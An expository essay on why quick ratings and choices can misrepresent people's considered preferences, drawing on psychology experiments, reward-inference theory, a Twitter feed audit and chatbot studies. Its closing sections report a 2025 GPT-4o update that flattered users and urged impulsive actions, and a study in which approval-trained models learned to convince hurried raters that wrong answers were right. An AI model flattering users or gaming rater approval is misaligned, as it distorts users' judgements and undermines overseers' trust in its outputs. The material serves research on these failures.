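For some ratings, a person's view after reflection seems to be worth less than her first reaction, although all three targets are based on the assumption that it is worth more.

In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The students' ratings correlated with the trained tasters' ranking at an average of 0.55 among those who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 among those who had.

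The students who gave reasons were probably basing their ratings on different qualities, not just rating with more random error. If giving reasons had only added random error, their ratings would have had to spread out about five times as widely to reduce the correlation from 0.55 to 0.11, and a nine-point scale hardly leaves room for that.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they mention whatever is easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. Suppose flavour makes up 80% of a taster's first reaction and texture 20%, but she gives them equal weight after writing about them because texture is easier to describe. Jam A scores 8 for flavour and 4 for texture, and jam B scores 6 and 9. She initially prefers jam A by 7.2 to 6.6, but after writing she prefers jam B by 7.5 to 6. If most tasters find texture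 easier to describe, averaging the ratings they give after analysis will not restore the original order.

The experts' ranking is a doubtful standard, because a student can reasonably prefer the jam they ranked 44th. Wilson and colleagues later used a better standard in *Introspecting about Reasons can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). Participants chose a poster to take home, some of them after thinking about their reasons. Those participants tended to choose a different type of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. The researchers suggest that the effect of the analysis had worn off and people's first feelings had returned. If so, the quick reaction was closer than the analysed one to what people preferred after three weeks. Time and analysis, both forms of deliberation, led to different answers here.

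Analysis can also add noise. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis (2009) had people rate the same items more than once and found that those who deliberated were less consistent than those who relied on first impressions, possibly because different considerations come to mind each time. Collecting more ratings would average out that kind of error but take longer.

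These results do not support the stronger idea that people make their best decisions without conscious thought. In 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people who had read about several cars chose better after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of thinking. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to repeat this kind of result with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. Their review of earlier experiments suggested that the positive results came mainly from studies with too few participants to be reliable. Their study tested distraction after reading a list of facts, so it doesn't contradict the jam experiment, where people tasted what they rated. But both lines of research began with small samples, so the large drop in the jam correlations may be partly luck.

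### Liking against price

A comparison published in 2021 found that ratings of liking predicted people's choices better than the amounts they were willing to pay, even though asking about payment should encourage more careful answers. Some researchers ask people how much they would pay, and sometimes make them pay it, because giving a rating costs nothing.

Naming a price takes an extra step, because a person has to turn her liking for a snack into a sum of money. Even if she knows at once that she prefers crisps to chocolate, she may think about what shops charge or how much cash she has when she prices them. Suppose she likes one snack one unit more than another, and each rating of liking has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 units. Her two ratings will be in the right order 84% of the time. If turning liking into money doubles the error, her two prices will be in the right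 order only 69% of the time.

A rating can predict choices without measuring a deliberated preference. If attractive packaging affects both a quick rating and the choice that follows, the rating will predict the choice partly because they share a bias. The result is a good reason not to assume that a question is more accurate because it involves money and takes longer to answer, but it doesn't show that people would still agree with their liking ratings a month later.

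A quick rating is likely to be the better measure when the rater has already experienced what matters about an item and the aim is to predict how much she will enjoy it. Ratings of food, music and speakers' voices often meet these conditions. Asking her to explain her rating in these cases adds no information about the item, and may draw her attention to whatever is easiest to describe. Quick ratings lose this advantage when she hasn't experienced something important about the item. For example, a viewer who has heard ten minutes of a lecture knows whether she likes the speaker's voice, but she can't work out by introspection whether the dates are right.

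## What a learning system infers when it takes bias for noise

A viewer may give a lecture a thumbs-up because of its content, the speaker's voice or a habit of liking everything on the channel, but a learning system records only the rating. To work out what she wants, the system needs an assumption about how preferences lead to ratings, such as the noisy-choice model. When that model is false, the system treats some of her biases as preferences. Depending on the bias, this error can be harmless or can reverse the inferred ranking of her preferences.

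### Opposite preferences that fit the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a utility function plus a planner, the procedure that turns her utilities into choices. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. They suppose the system already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so observing her further would add nothing.

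Suppose a viewer always clicks on the livelier of two lectures. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Lively lectures | Perfectly |
| Dull lectures | She always picks the one she wants least |
| Accurate lectures | She mistakes liveliness for accuracy |
| Nothing in particular | From habit |

An explanation like the second one exists for everybody, however absurd it looks. If whatever a person does in each situation has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, she is a perfect maximiser. If the sign of every utility is reversed and she always picks the option with the lowest one, her behaviour is the same. Any utility function fits any behaviour, because the planner could be a fixed list of actions that doesn't depend on utilities. So whatever a system does on her behalf, the loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some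 utility function that fits her behaviour.

When several theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and utility function. Any such program also contains the person's behaviour, since running the planner on the utilities produces it. Going the other way, a few extra lines turn a program for her behaviour into the perfect maximiser, the perfect minimiser or the creature of habit. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than these three. And whatever the true explanation is, two minus signs turn it into its opposite, which is about equally simple. (The argument assumes a programming language that can express such steps briefly, and no one has an agreed definition of a reasonable language.)

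The true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. For instance, it would have to specify how strongly a social security number affects a buyer's offer for a keyboard and, separately, her offer for a bottle of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments for this claim and call it a conjecture.

The designers of a recommender are unlikely to assume that users always choose what they want least, but they could plausibly mistake a bias for a preference. Suppose a viewer's ratings rise with accuracy, and an engaging speaker adds 0.3 stars. She may want only accuracy and be biased towards engaging speakers, or she may want both. The two explanations use the same numbers, so they are equally simple and make identical predictions, and collecting more of her ratings would not show which is right.

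An observer needs extra assumptions to settle this, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a mistake. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's cards by the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and think he will because he seems confident. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would show which explanation is right only if the observer assumes that she wants the same thing in both hands and acts on what she knows.

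People constantly make assumptions like these and often agree on them. For the student with the history thesis, we need only assume that her verdict after five hours with the sources counts for more than her click. The noisy-choice model instead assumes that people choose better options more often and that their errors don't favour any particular option. This rules out the perfect minimiser, but it also attributes the 0.3 stars to the viewer's preferences, even if they come from something else.

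### Close or hidden

Suppose viewers split almost evenly between two lectures. Under the noisy-choice model, the lectures must be almost equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that viewers would also split evenly if one lecture were much better and few of them could tell. Xing's model is

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

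Value here means what the person would judge an option to be worth after processing all the relevant information. The default is any influence on the choice unrelated to this value, such as the order or format of the options. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that measures how strongly the true difference in value affects the choice. It plays the same role as β, but it can differ from one pair to the next.

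The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much information is worth the effort of acquiring. If each unit of information takes effort κ to acquire, the best strategy leads to a formula of this kind, with attention equal to 1/κ. Xing derives the formula exactly only for a special case and otherwise treats it as a reasonable approximation.

If two lectures differ in value by 0.1 and attention is 1, the log-odds are 0.1 and the better lecture gets 52.5% of the choices. If they differ by 2 and attention is 0.05, it also gets 52.5%. The noisy-choice model with β = 1 therefore estimates a gap of 0.1 in both cases, even though which lecture a site recommends matters a great deal in the second case and hardly at all in the first. The student's lecture, which has errors that only research would reveal, is an example of the second case.

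The information that each choice carries about the true gap also falls with the square of attention. Suppose one of two lectures is better by 1 and a system has to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, it needs at least 4 choices if attention is 1 and at least 325 if attention is 0.1. Developers often save money by asking about the pairs where people seem most divided, which look the most informative. But if people are divided because the difference is hidden, their answers are close to random.

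A bias does more harm when attention is low. Suppose an accurate lecture is better than an inaccurate one by 1, but the inaccurate one has an engaging speaker, which creates a default of 0.3 in its favour at every level of attention. With attention of 1, the log-odds for the accurate lecture are 0.7 and it wins 67% of the time. With attention of 0.2, they are −0.1 and it wins only 48% of the time.

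### Every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Uneven attention can produce a false ranking even without any default. In Xing's example, three options have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People notice the difference between B and C easily but find A hard to compare with either. B and C might be two animated lectures on the same topic, and A a dense one by a specialist. The observed log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.4, the choices look like this:

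| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority chooses the better lecture in every pair. No set of scores can reproduce these log-odds, because they don't sum to zero around the cycle, but maximum likelihood will still produce scores. Set C's score to zero and call the others a and b. When the log-odds are small and each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are very nearly those that minimise

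(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so B overtakes A.

If viewers compare each pair 100 times, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 and C wins 52. When all pairs appear equally often, more total wins mean a higher fitted score, so B ranks first. Most of its wins are against C, which it beats easily. The exact scores for ε = 0.4 imply that B would win 53% of its comparisons with A, although viewers choose A 60% of the time. If B and C were shown together half as often as the other pairs, A would rank narrowly first, with no change in what viewers want or notice.

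A more flexible model would not solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that if the defaults are unknown, any values can fit the observed choices, because the defaults can account for whatever the values do not. Assuming no defaults, the choices in the example reveal the order A, B, C, but values of 2, 1 and 0 fit as well as values of 100, 1 and 0. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, applied to ordinary comparison data.

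### Cycles in votes between chatbots

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. After removing ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. The test splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a part that runs in cycles. Chance produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the noisy-choice model was true. Cycles made up 4.2% of the real pattern, measured by squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations. Under the noisy-choice model, the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008.

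So one score per chatbot does not fully describe these votes. It is much less certain that attention is the reason. The votes pool many people and many questions, and as Xing acknowledges, pooling alone can create cycles, just as one viewer's changing moods can. The site also chose which chatbots to compare. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to a probability of 0.06, and it disappeared when pairs with few votes were included as well.

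Xing also divided the votes by subject. The excess of cycles was largest for coding questions, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, though with so few votes this could be chance. Xing thinks this pattern would be expected if attention were the cause, since code is hard to check. But mathematics is also hard to check, and it showed no excess.

The departure from the model is small. After allowing for chance, describing the votes with a single score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. This supports using the scores to predict votes, but it is little evidence about bias, because a bias that all voters share, such as a preference for long answers, creates no cycles.

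People can differ greatly in how strongly a real difference affects their choices. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Xing estimates that the same difference had six times as large an effect on the log-odds of choice for some participants as for others. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in the true difference, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

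Response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest. Xing suggests that recording response times would help to distinguish close options from differences the viewer can't see. In the diffusion model, however, the viewer gathers evidence equally slowly in both cases, so both should take a long time. Response times can show that somebody was hasty, but probably not that she was looking in the wrong place. The experiment didn't test this, since both bars were in plain view.

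### How far a small bias can mislead

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred utilities. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can. When people choose from a continuous range, a bias that changes the probabilities of their choices by an arbitrarily small amount can still produce an error in the utilities of more than half the largest possible, measured in squared distance.

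In the simplest example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter θ describes her preference, which ranges from low numbers when θ is close to 0 to high numbers when it is close to 1. Her θ is close to 0, and she behaves exactly as the noisy-choice model predicts, except that she greatly overrates a tiny interval around the number 1. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes her behaviour overall. But if the system observes only one choice, and that choice is 1, it infers that her θ is close to 1.

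The proof works by placing the bias exactly where the data are, which real biases would rarely do. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases. The main one is that, as a utility parameter rises, a choice that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. If raising the utility of chocolate makes someone stop choosing vanilla, raising it further should not bring her back to vanilla. Under this condition (strictly, a stronger version called strong log-concavity), the average squared error in the utilities is at most

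(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish between different utilities. As the model of the person improves, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze where going up is the best move when a reward is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for both a low value and a high one.

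Even when the condition holds, a small error in utility can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, now measured in log-odds, the accurate lecture is better by 0.2, but bias favors the inaccurate one by 0.3. The accurate lecture should win 55% of comparisons but wins 47.5%. The divergence between these two percentages is only 0.011. With c just under 0.25, the formula limits the error to about 0.30. The actual error is 0.3, so the guarantee holds, but the inaccurate lecture still ranks first.

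Hong and colleagues simulated biased people in mazes and in a computer game about landing a spacecraft, and found that errors in the inferred utilities grew gradually with the bias. They also recorded ten people playing the game. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. A program inferred the pad's position from these flights more accurately as its model of the players came closer to how they flew. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in more of the players' recorded behaviour, which assumes that one already knows what the bias looks like.

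Errors about how much people care about the future may be especially harmful. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that, for a very wide range of models, even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, which measures how much less someone values later rewards, can in principle lead to a badly wrong utility function. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the damage from the same kind of error, but they assume that the correct utilities are unique and that the smoothness condition holds. The later paper allows utility functions of any shape, so the two results are compatible.

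### Mistaking short sight for noise

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares what a program infers about a person's utilities when it is given her bias with what it infers when it treats her errors as random. It uses simulated people because real people's true utilities are unknown. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic, and some cared only about the best moment of an experience.

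In one of their mazes, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A program that assumes her errors are random infers that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one. She makes the same choice every time, so more observations make the program more confident in this mistake. Similarly, a viewer who judges lectures by their first five minutes will keep choosing those with good openings, and a system that treats her choices as noisy judgments of whole lectures will infer that she doesn't much care what comes later.

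Such errors could be so large that the program would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess. This may be partly because Chan and colleagues set β to 10 for the noisy-choice model. With that setting, when one option is better by 0.5, the program gives a person more than a 99% chance of choosing it, so it treats each short-sighted choice as very strong evidence.

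In many cases, a program given the type of bias but not its exact strength still did much better than one that treated the bias as noise. Even a program given the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness did better. This suggests that a rough correction for a known bias is often worth making, although the simulated people each had only one bias, while real people have several at once.

Chan and colleagues also found that some biases make people's preferences easier to infer, provided the program models them correctly. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic. The driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, including a strong or weak desire for speed. The program's error is its average log loss, which is 1.386 for someone guessing among the four at random:

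| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Error after watching |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about her preferences, because she merged in much the same way whatever they were. The short-sighted drivers revealed theirs, because they swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they did not.

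Noise can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always chooses the better of two lectures reveals which one she prefers, but not by how much. If she makes random errors and β is known, how often she chooses the better lecture also reveals the size of the gap. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about which of many utility functions she has, while the probabilities of a noisy person's choices identify it exactly. The advantage depends on knowing β, and they acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

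### What a lower β can absorb

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the noisy-choice model often works better than these results might suggest if β is estimated instead of assumed. They gave simulated people a known goal, measured how well their behaviour served it, and chose the β that fitted best. They then used this β to infer goals that the program was not given.

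For people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moment, the fitted β led to better decisions than the usual default of 1. With a lower β, the program treats a person's choices as weaker evidence, which is correct whether her errors are random or not. For people who were too optimistic or pessimistic, fitting β made little difference. The best β for an optimist varied a lot between goals, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to the next. For most biases, a correct model of the bias still did much better than the fitted β.

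Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a system knows that one of two lectures is better by 1 but not which, and starts with no opinion. The viewer's true β is 0.5, so she chooses the better lecture 62% of the time. After five choices, there is a 28% chance that the worse lecture has won most of them. If it has won three to two, the system's confidence in the worse lecture depends on the β it assumes:

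| Assumed β | Confidence that the worse lecture is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99% |

A system that assumes a β of 0.1 learns too little from the five choices, but other evidence, such as a review by a historian, can still change its estimates. The same evidence will hardly change the estimates of a system that assumes a β of 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when somebody makes a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to that mistake under her true utilities falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If she never makes mistakes, her true utilities remain among the best-fitting ones even when the assumed β is too low.

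They also tested the method on seven people, who guided a figure around a grid and compared pairs of routes. The researchers had made the controls slippery, so people often failed to take the route they intended. Fitting β helped the program learn from these attempts but made no difference to what it learned from the comparisons, which people got almost entirely right. The study is tiny and the researchers built the difficulty into it, but it supports using a different β for each type of feedback.

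β is harder to measure for ratings of lectures, because a researcher can't tell a viewer what to prefer. The researcher could use pairs in which one lecture is known to be better. If the known faults are obvious, such as bad sound, viewers will usually pick the better lecture and the estimated β will be high. That estimate would be too high for lectures with hidden errors, and overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it.

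### When no β can help

A lower β works well when a bias weakens every preference by about the same proportion. If all the log-odds are half what they would have been after deliberation, halving β restores the correct gaps. Even without that correction, the ranking would be right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong β never changes how the noisy-choice model ranks a person's possible courses of action, if she really is a noisy chooser.

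Some departures from the noisy-choice model are harmless if the system only needs to find the best option. With unlimited data, a system that assumes noisy choice will correctly identify the best option if and only if people choose it more often than any other, however their remaining choices are distributed. Ranking everything correctly, including gambles between options, is more demanding because the system must also learn the relative sizes of the differences in value between options. It is guaranteed to do so only if people follow the noisy-choice model exactly, for some value of β.

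For the first of these results, Skalse and Abate consider only data that some set of utilities could have produced. No utilities could produce the three log-odds in Xing's example, so the wrong lecture can come first there even though every majority is right. A site that showed all three lectures together and counted viewers' choices would avoid this error if viewers chose A most often.

If a bias is strong enough to make most people choose the worse option, no positive β will correct it. Suppose a lecture site measures β on ten pairs of lectures, and in every pair one lecture is truly better by 1. In eight pairs, viewers choose the better lecture 73% of the time. In the other two, the worse lecture has an engaging speaker, and viewers choose the better one only 38% of the time. On average viewers are right 66% of the time, so the best-fitting β is 0.66. The site then treats all its viewers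 as noisier than they are on the first eight pairs, and it still ranks the lectures in the last two pairs in the wrong order.

With enough data, the lower β makes the mistake larger. A share of 38% means log-odds of −0.5. With β = 1, the site would infer that the better lecture is worse by 0.5, and with β = 0.66, that it is worse by 0.75. As β approaches zero, the inferred gap grows without limit, and at zero the choices carry no information. A negative β, which assumes that viewers tend to choose what they like less, would correct the two biased pairs but reverse the eight that were right. To correct only the two, the site needs evidence, other than the clicks, about which lectures have misled its viewers.

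## Recommenders and chatbots trained on quick reactions

If a lecture site merely displays its viewers' ratings, a biased rating misinforms whoever reads it. Most sites also use ratings to decide what to show. This makes bias more harmful, because the lecture with the highest rating is more likely than most to be overrated. Suppose the true quality of lectures varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, and viewers overrate or underrate each lecture by an amount that varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 stars. So many viewers have rated every lecture that the noise has averaged out. If both quantities follow bell curves, four-fifths of the top lecture's lead over the average lecture will typically reflect quality and one-fifth will reflect bias:

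| Lectures to choose from | Lead of the top lecture | Part due to quality | Part due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 stars | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 stars | 1.38 | 0.34 |

The average lecture isn't overrated, but the highest-rated of 10,000 is overrated by a third of a star. It is still far better than average, so choosing by ratings works well in this example. It works badly when something that raises ratings also lowers quality, especially if people can add more of it. Lecturers who notice that checking facts doesn't improve their ratings can stop checking. Chatbot developers go further, because they adjust a program until its answers score as highly as possible, and the program will learn to flatter if flattery scores well.

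### One viewer with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of people who watch more than they want to. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, although she may be hoping that someone will take it away.

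In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. While she is still interested, videos are worth v to her on average. She remains interested after each video with probability q, and once she loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her. Watching any video means giving up an alternative worth W to her.

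On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos and gains v − W from each. She then watches another p/(1 − p) videos because the impulsive self keeps going, and loses W on each. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If a visit would leave her worse off on average, she doesn't open the site at all. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| p | Videos watched | Welfare |
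|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As a site made its videos more tempting, a user's sessions would lengthen steadily until she abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the site can vary only how tempting its videos are, the level of temptation that produces the longest sessions leaves her with zero welfare, so she would be just as well off without the site.

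Sessions also lengthen when videos hold her interest for longer. If p is zero and q rises from 0.9 to 0.933, she again watches 15 videos, but her welfare is 7.5. The site can't distinguish the two cases by the length of her sessions.

A change often makes videos both more tempting and more enjoyable. Suppose v is 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 videos to 11 and welfare rises from 5 to 6. As p rises further to about 0.9, sessions lengthen to 18.6 videos and welfare falls to zero. Longer sessions therefore accompany higher welfare at first but lower welfare later, and data on session length alone don't show where the turning point is.

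The site in this model is meant to make its users happy, but it fails because its design assumes that their choices reflect what they want. Temptation biases those choices, so more data would not help. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, uses another model of temptation and similarly concludes that a system cannot recover what a person preferred before the temptation arose if it treats her tempted choices as rational.

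The model assumes that users know how a visit will turn out on average, so they never keep returning to a site that makes them worse off. Real users may underestimate how long they will stay, in which case the harm could be greater than the model allows. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that only the reflective self's utility counts as welfare. This is reasonable for someone who regrets her evening, but it can't be confirmed from her viewing history.

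### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, then showed users all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they asked several questions, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

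The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. Users judged what the tweets expressed, and GPT-4's judgments gave similar results.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
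| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking had selected, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is a poor guide in general. But when the tweets were political, users preferred the most recent ones to those the ranking had selected. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so the ranking seems to have selected political tweets that held people's attention even though they said they wanted less of them.

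Users' answers about whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown were also quick ratings, given about twenty in a row. They are probably better evidence of what people want than lingering is, since people linger over things that annoy them, but these ratings aren't deliberated preferences.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by these answers, selecting the ten each user most wanted from the roughly twenty they had seen. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both feeds. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ detectably between the feeds.

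So asking people what they want might have the drawback of showing them even less of the other side. Whether this is a bias depends on what they would say after more thought. A reader who wants to understand both sides may still reject each tweet from the other side because it irritates her, and her answers would then misrepresent what she wants. Another reader might calmly decide that she doesn't want political opponents in her feed. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side more deliberately than their racial or religious group.

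The drawback may also be smaller than it looks. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets must have tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more tweets from their own side than in the other feeds. The simulation also had few tweets to choose from, about half of which came from the engagement ranking. A real site could look for civil tweets from the other side.

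The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the audit measured their feelings immediately after each tweet, which may not last. In field experiments on Facebook and Instagram that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2023, changing how the feed ranked posts had no significant effect on hostility between parties over up to three months. But such experiments change the feeds of only some users, so they can't show what would happen if everyone who posts learned that anger no longer attracts an audience.

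### The chatbot that flattered its users

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training a language model on people's approval can make it better at convincing raters with limited time that its wrong answers are right. Since then, the problem has appeared in chatbots that millions of people use.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

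The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, since it may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer. OpenAI initially judged that several changes, each of which had looked good, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

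A small increase in the weight given to thumbs ratings can make training push a chatbot toward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs ratings give them 0 and 0.5. If the thumbs ratings count for 30% of the score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.64. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.60.

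OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. The results were good, but the tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they relied on the same kind of reaction that had helped cause it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, though none measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

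OpenAI hasn't said how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from other changes, such as those to the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The case is good evidence that quick ratings can push a chatbot towards flattery, but without that breakdown it doesn't show how strongly.

### Flattering advice gets better ratings

Experiments can measure more precisely what users think of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

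The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot that took their side and half got one that criticised them. Those whose chatbot took their side:

- rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale
- were 13% more willing to use it again
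- felt 25% more certain that they had been in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

A difference of 0.46 points is modest. The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the flattered group would rate the chatbot higher than a random person from the criticised group about 59% of the time. But a developer who chose between the two chatbots by average ratings from 400 people in each group would almost always choose the flattering one.

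In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes where forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a single reply and then wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. These messages are the study's closest measure of conduct, since the other results are about what people intended to do. Nobody checked weeks later whether the participants in the live chats had apologised, or whether they still thought the advice was good.

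Some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. The second group rated the reply lower but was influenced by it just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't mean a user has ignored the advice.

The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of flattery itself, because they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper from 2025. Some of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of a chatbot that condemned users whatever they said. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. That objection is weaker for the imagined disputes,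 where most readers thought the writer was at fault.

### Ratings before and after regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used an automated system to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to judgments or actions that don't reflect her own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her, declaring her partner "toxic", and writing every message she sends to someone she is dating. Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic puts them at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

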